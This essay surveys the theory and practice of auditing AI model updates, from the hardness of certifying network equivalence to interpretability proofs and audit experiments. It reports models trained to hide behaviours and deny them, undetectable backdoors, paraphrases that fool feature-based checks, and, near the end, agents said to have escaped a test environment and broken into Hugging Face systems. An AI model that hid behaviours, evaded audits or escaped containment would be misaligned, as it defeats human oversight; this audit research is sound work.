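Many updates are legitimate, and repeating a full audit after each one would be expensive. In *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (2026), the published version of their work on fairness audits, Ajarra and Basu ask which updates leave the audited property unchanged. When the property is statistical parity, the model's owner supplies examples labelled by the current model and announces the class of models from which it will choose a replacement. The auditor estimates the current gap between the two groups' acceptance rates and looks for replacements with the same gap, within a tolerance ε. A weak audit has to find one such replacement, while a strong audit has to find the whole set, which they call the prospect class.

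The difficulty depends on a quantity called the SP dimension, which ignores differences between models that don't affect parity. Suppose an audit looks at one person from the first group and two from the second, and the replacement model will separate accepted from rejected people with a straight line. If the three aren't in a row, such lines can produce all eight patterns of decisions, so the VC dimension is at least 3. But the eight patterns give only five different gaps between the groups' acceptance rates: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

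Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit needs labelled examples at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², and that their method comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum when the groups are similar in size. They also prove that no such audit is possible for a class with infinite VC dimension. For a finite list of 1,000 possible replacements, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 86,000 labelled examples if we take its constants literally.

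An auditor who waits until the owner has chosen a replacement needs a much smaller sample. By a standard bound, about 3,500 people from each group are enough to estimate that model's gap to within 0.05 with the same chance of failure, however complex the model is. The larger audit is useful only if the owner wants to know in advance which updates will pass.

The experiments are small. Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple classifier with a neural network or a random forest on two data sets, one about criminal reoffending and one about students' grades. With 1,000 labelled examples, they report errors of 0.023 and 0.008 in the estimated gap, although they also describe the error as staying below 0.005. They leave language models to future work.

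Two models can have equal parity gaps or equal refusal rates and still disagree on individual inputs. An update that reversed every one of the old model's decisions would leave the size of the parity gap unchanged, so it would belong to the prospect class. A regulator who cares only about parity could accept that update, but one who approved particular refusals couldn't.

### Agents with memory and tools

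An agent is a model that acts over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser and with notes from earlier sessions. Its response depends on its earlier steps, tools and notes as well as on the user's prompt. Twenty yes-or-no features of the setting, such as whether the agent can run code or send email, give about a million settings. Comparing two agents on the million prompts in every setting would lengthen the string from a million bits to about a trillion.

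Memory adds far more possible inputs, since a one-kilobyte notes file can hold 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different texts, and any of them might change a decision. The agent can also rewrite the file after the audit, even if the model's weights stay the same. An auditor can make two runs comparable by giving both agents the same notes and replaying recorded results from their tools. The certificate then covers only those notes and results. It remains correct about them even if the agent later reads a web page that leads it to answer a question it used to refuse.

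The communication bound grows much less than the number of cases. The weights determine the response to every combination of prompt, notes and tool results, so for the trillion-parameter model the weight file still limits the bound to about 16 trillion bits. The file size sets no comparable limit on the number of questions needed by an auditor who can only ask questions, because the two models could differ with just one of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible notes files.

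## What full access to the weights settles

In the communication model, an auditor who holds the weights of both models needs nothing more from the developer, because the sixth premise allows unlimited computation. In practice the auditor still has to do the computation, and the amount depends on which inputs the certificate must cover.

The auditor can afford to run the new model on all million prompts. Based on Solberg's figures for proving a million replies from a model with 32 billion parameters, producing the replies without proofs would cost roughly $1,300 to $1,600, if cost scales with time.

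But users can send far more than a million different prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. To certify agreement on all of them, an auditor has to reason from the weights instead of running the models on each prompt.

### Comparing two networks

Plain ReLU networks are the best understood case. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) study how hard it is to count the pieces in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. They show that for a network with one hidden layer, a computer can tell in polynomial time whether there is more than one piece. This means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

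That is enough to compare two such networks. Subtracting one from the other gives a larger network, still with one hidden layer. The two original networks compute the same function exactly when this difference has a single piece and is zero at n + 1 well-chosen points, where n is the number of inputs. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) has two units that both bend at z = 0. The first term's slope rises by 1 there and the second's falls by 1, so the bends cancel and the function is z.

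With two hidden layers, a unit in the second layer bends wherever the combined output of the first crosses zero, which can happen in exponentially many places. Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether the network has one linear piece or several is then NP-hard, and remains so for any larger fixed number of layers. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives another reason why comparison is hard. If the output of a network with one hidden layer passes through a final ReLU, the result is zero everywhere exactly when the original output is never positive. Checking that it is never positive is already hard, so telling the extended network from one that always outputs zero is just as hard.

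A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" answer does. Asking whether two networks differ is an NP problem, because an input on which they disagree proves that they do. Asking whether they are the same is a coNP problem, and nobody knows any short evidence that works for every matching pair. In the communication model, too, 21 bits could prove a difference, while proving agreement took a million. That million-bit bound is a theorem, but the hardness of comparing networks rests on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that NP and coNP differ.

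Tolerating small differences doesn't make the computation easy. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) presents a proof that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) later found a flaw in the proof that the problem is in NP, but the proof of hardness doesn't depend on that part.

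Some pairs of models are easy to compare. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives a polynomial-time test for networks with a bottleneck in their layer widths and no exceptional weight settings, and finds that the problem becomes hard again if either condition is dropped. A developer that has only reordered and rescaled hidden units can also send the auditor the new order and the scaling factors, and the auditor can then confirm in one pass over the weights that the function is unchanged. This method covers the harmless rescaling that a weight fingerprint rejects, but not a retrained model that happens to behave like the old one.

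For transformers, the known results are worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers a simplified kind in which each attention head looks at exactly one earlier position and inputs can be any length. Deciding whether two of these transformers are equivalent can take memory exponential in their size, so no algorithm is fast on every pair. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. The proof uses transformers that encode very large counters, which a real language model may not contain. The paper also cites a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary softmax attention and numbers of unlimited precision, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer.

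Real models have fixed precision and a limited context, so in principle an auditor could compare two of them by trying every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) aims to improve on this by converting transformers into weighted automata, which are simpler and easier to compare. The conversion uses a matrix whose size grows as the vocabulary size to the power 2θ, where θ is the method's truncation point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and θ = 3, the matrix has on the order of 10³⁰ entries. Nobody has yet run the method on a real transformer.

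### Finding a leak and certifying that there is none

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study a language model that holds a secret. An auditor declares a set of allowed prompts, such as all those up to a certain length, and wants to know whether any of them makes the model reveal protected text. Comparing two models is the same type of question, because a program that runs both and prints a marker when their decisions differ "leaks" exactly when the models disagree on some allowed prompt.

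Anyone with the model can check a leaking prompt by running it once. Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. The proof builds models out of logic puzzles, which are lists of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C". One layer of units checks the conditions, and a final unit fires only if they all hold, which makes the model print the protected text. The model can leak only if the puzzle has a solution. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try, and no known method is fast on every puzzle, even though the auditor can read all the conditions in the weights.

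It follows that no certificate format can cover every safe model while staying short and quick to check, unless NP equals coNP. So the developer can't always do the hard work itself and send the auditor a short, quickly checked proof that leaves no chance of error.

Random sampling can add to the difficulty. If the model samples its words, the auditor has to bound the probability of a leak for every prompt, and for even one prompt that may mean adding up the probabilities of exponentially many sequences of random choices. Feng and Stiller show that this extra difficulty disappears when the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities that the model computes. Their result covers a refusal expressed as a single token, as long as the table describes the sampler actually in use, but generally not a refusal that follows a page of sampled reasoning.

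A simple enough model can be easy to certify. Suppose a model has one attention head and its decision depends on the sign of β + A/B, where A and B are sums with one term per token and B is always positive. Multiplying by B gives βB + A, which has the same sign and is also a sum with one term per token. To find out whether any prompt can make it positive, the auditor can pick the token with the largest term at each position separately and check whether the total is positive. With 1,000 positions and two allowed tokens at each, that means evaluating 2,000 terms instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

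With two heads the expression is β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Clearing the denominators now multiplies sums together, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at all the others. As a result, exact certification becomes coNP-complete. It stays easy for models that process short stretches of text locally before a single global head, but two layers of global attention make it hard. Large language models have dozens of layers, each with many heads.

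The developer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system. Feng and Stiller point out that a trusted filter on the outputs guarantees that protected text never gets out, whatever the model does. A similar wrapper would guarantee the one-sided standard, under which the update must refuse whatever the approved model refused. It would run the approved model on each prompt and pass the prompt to the update only if the approved model answers it. An auditor would then have to check only the wrapper, but answering a request would require running both models.

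Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses compared with an exhaustive one. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each secret they ran all 4,096 prompts that a fixed template allowed. Of 48 combinations of model version and secret, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in 41% of those 30. Thirteen of the 30 leaked on seven prompts or fewer. When only one prompt leaks, an auditor needs to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

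With 256 tries, concentrating on prompts that resembled earlier leaks typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. It still typically missed 43% of the leaking combinations, because the auditor has nothing to imitate until it finds the first leak.

The complete check also had limits. One combination leaked when the prompts ran in batches of eight but not when each ran alone, and a single prompt accounted for the difference. A separate search with other prompts also recovered that secret. A clean result on all 4,096 prompts therefore showed only that those prompts caused no leak when run in that way.

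All the hardness results in this area concern worst cases, and ordinary training may never produce a model that contains a hard computational problem. But a dishonest developer might build one in deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours are impossible to find efficiently even with full access to the weights.

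### Proofs built on an explanation of the model

To certify untested inputs, an auditor needs a reason why a model handles them the same way as the tested ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out, might supply one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

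There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run a model on all of them. The 151 trained models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Gross and colleagues found that the models attend most to the larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The researchers used this explanation and the models' design to prove lower bounds on accuracy with less computation than running every input.

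One shortcut relies on how attention averages over its inputs. Suppose the input is 17, 5, 40, 23. If the model is right on the sequences that mix only 40, 23 and 17, and on those that mix only 40, 23 and 5, then it must also be right on the original input, so the auditor doesn't need to test any input with four different numbers. Other shortcuts replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and use the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

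| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Test only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row takes about four million times less computation than the one in the top row, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Some of the other proofs that took little computation guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero for models that were nearly always right.

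In this task, accuracy means agreement with a reference function that returns the largest number. Two models each certified to be at least 95.31% accurate can disagree on at most 9.38% of inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Their true disagreement would typically be at most 0.16%. A short proof can therefore certify rough agreement with much less computation than testing requires, but it can't certify exact agreement.

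Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Their checking program builds an idealised network from a proposed explanation, calculates the right answer's lead over the others, and bounds how far the real network can deviate from the idealised one. Where the lead exceeds that bound, the real network must also be right. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Explanations from earlier papers, used alone, gave no useful bound.

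A wrong explanation makes this guarantee weaker but never false. So the developer, which knows its model best, could write the explanation, and the auditor wouldn't have to trust it.

The layers of a transformer that process each token separately, which contain most of the nonlinear computation, are harder to explain than the rest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains them in models that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron in the layer computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the neurons approximate an integral. Standard error estimates for such approximations then bound the layer's output from the weights, without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

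Each of these proofs took researchers a good deal of work on one narrow task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to produce them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof then follows the largest possible error through the model. If layer l can stretch an error by a factor of at most Kₗ, and the crosscoder's own inaccuracy adds eₗ, the error bound after that layer is

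εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + eₗ.

Suppose each of 20 layers can at most double an error and adds 0.01 of its own. The bound after the last layer is about 10,500, even if the actual errors mostly cancel and stay tiny. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. Gross and colleagues had found the same problem within a single layer. They approximated three matrices separately, and each approximation was accurate, but the combined bound was useless.

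*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that such proofs still work only on small models. One workaround is to make the model easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism inside GPT-2 with a short symbolic program, and a solver proves that the new part is equivalent to a reference program on 1,280 fixed prompts. The proof applies to the altered model, not to GPT-2 as released.

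Interpretability tools can also mislead an auditor. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that auditors usually read features from a simpler network that stands in for part of the model. In their example, the features for one sentence describe growing a pathogen culture. When the sentence is reworded with synonyms, the features describe workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

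They measured this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a rewording. For one stand-in network for GPT-2, replacing a single word left about eight or nine of the 20 in place in the worst layer, and a full paraphrase left about two. This is partly due to the model itself, whose next word changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff can prove limits on how far a stand-in departs from the layer it imitates, and special training tightened those limits by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 features would survive a rewording, and their verifier can't yet handle a whole model at once.

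### How much access helps in practice

Most audits look for problems instead of proving that there are none, and access may help with this even when certification isn't feasible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much it helps. They trained small networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times.

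In one task, the probe had to estimate a small classifier's parity gap between two groups. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the probe is limited mainly by having too few of them.

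Another task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues score the probes by AUC, where chance is 0.5. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data it had. Letting it see the model's numerical score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05.

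An auditor with the weights wouldn't need a probe for this, because it could run the model on the original query and check whether the answer matched. In the experiment, the auditor had no access beyond the activations that the developer reported. A more careful cheat might falsify the activations too, but the experiment didn't test this.

For the remaining task, the probes had to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

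The same probes did much worse on kinds of lie that they hadn't seen in training. With all the access and data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by picking a wrong answer to avoid helping a user with harmful aims, two of the probes did slightly worse than chance. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. This complicates Srivastava's probe-based method, which depends on knowing how accurate the probe is.

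Goyal and colleagues note that a better-designed probe might do more with the same access, so their figures are minimums. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs. The third, lie detection, uses real language models but only benchmark conversations.

In a 2025 auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model didn't. The game can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and a single model is limited evidence.

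*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had been further trained not to confess it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

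| What the investigator could use | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | All | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text openings for the model to continue | All | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the activations toward honesty | All | 22.3% |
| Ordinary chat | Trained on documents about the behaviour, with the simpler training against confessing | 40.2% |
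| Chat, plus one white-box tool (average of five) | The same | 46.9% |

The tools that used the model's internals helped on the easier models but hardly at all on those that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, where success rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The best tools needed no access to the internals, although having the model continue raw text requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives.

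These results suggest that giving an auditor activations achieves little unless the auditor has methods for reading them. They don't show that white-box access has little value, because a stronger investigator might get more out of the internals. The investigator in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in a real model doesn't know whether anything was there.

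### Whether black-box audits are enough

Advocates of wider access argue that an auditor with the weights can build stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study its parts separately. They also argue that documents about training help the auditor decide what to test. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional black-box auditor, rejects a paper that made this case.

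The post mainly argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not why. If a hospital's algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor only has to show that it does, and the engineers should look for the cause. An auditor who is also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. mathbabe isn't worried about a system that passes the tests for the wrong reasons, as long as there are enough tests and it passes them consistently.

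This is convincing for the audits that the post describes, which use all the historical data the auditor can get to examine how a system treated actual people. The fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues also supports it, since queries mattered there but internals didn't. Comparing a model with an approved one also doesn't require explaining why the two differ.

The argument is weaker for behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Past records can't contain a response to a trigger that nobody has used, and the agents in AuditBench show how often plain questioning fails to expose a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. An auditor with complete records of real use also has a lot of access, though of a different kind, and many developers would be as reluctant to share user conversations as weights.

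### What outside auditors get to see

Much of what outsiders know about AI systems comes from what the companies publish. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers about the performance, safety and reliability of their models, and found that a reader could verify only 21% of them from what the developer had released. The most common problems were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and no access to the materials needed to repeat them.

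The AI labs that have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 must decide how much those auditors may see. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators who work inside a company and have extensive access, and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

An inquiry in August 2026 had some of the drawbacks of both. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions set in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also couldn't query the main model involved, which ruled out even a small sampling test.
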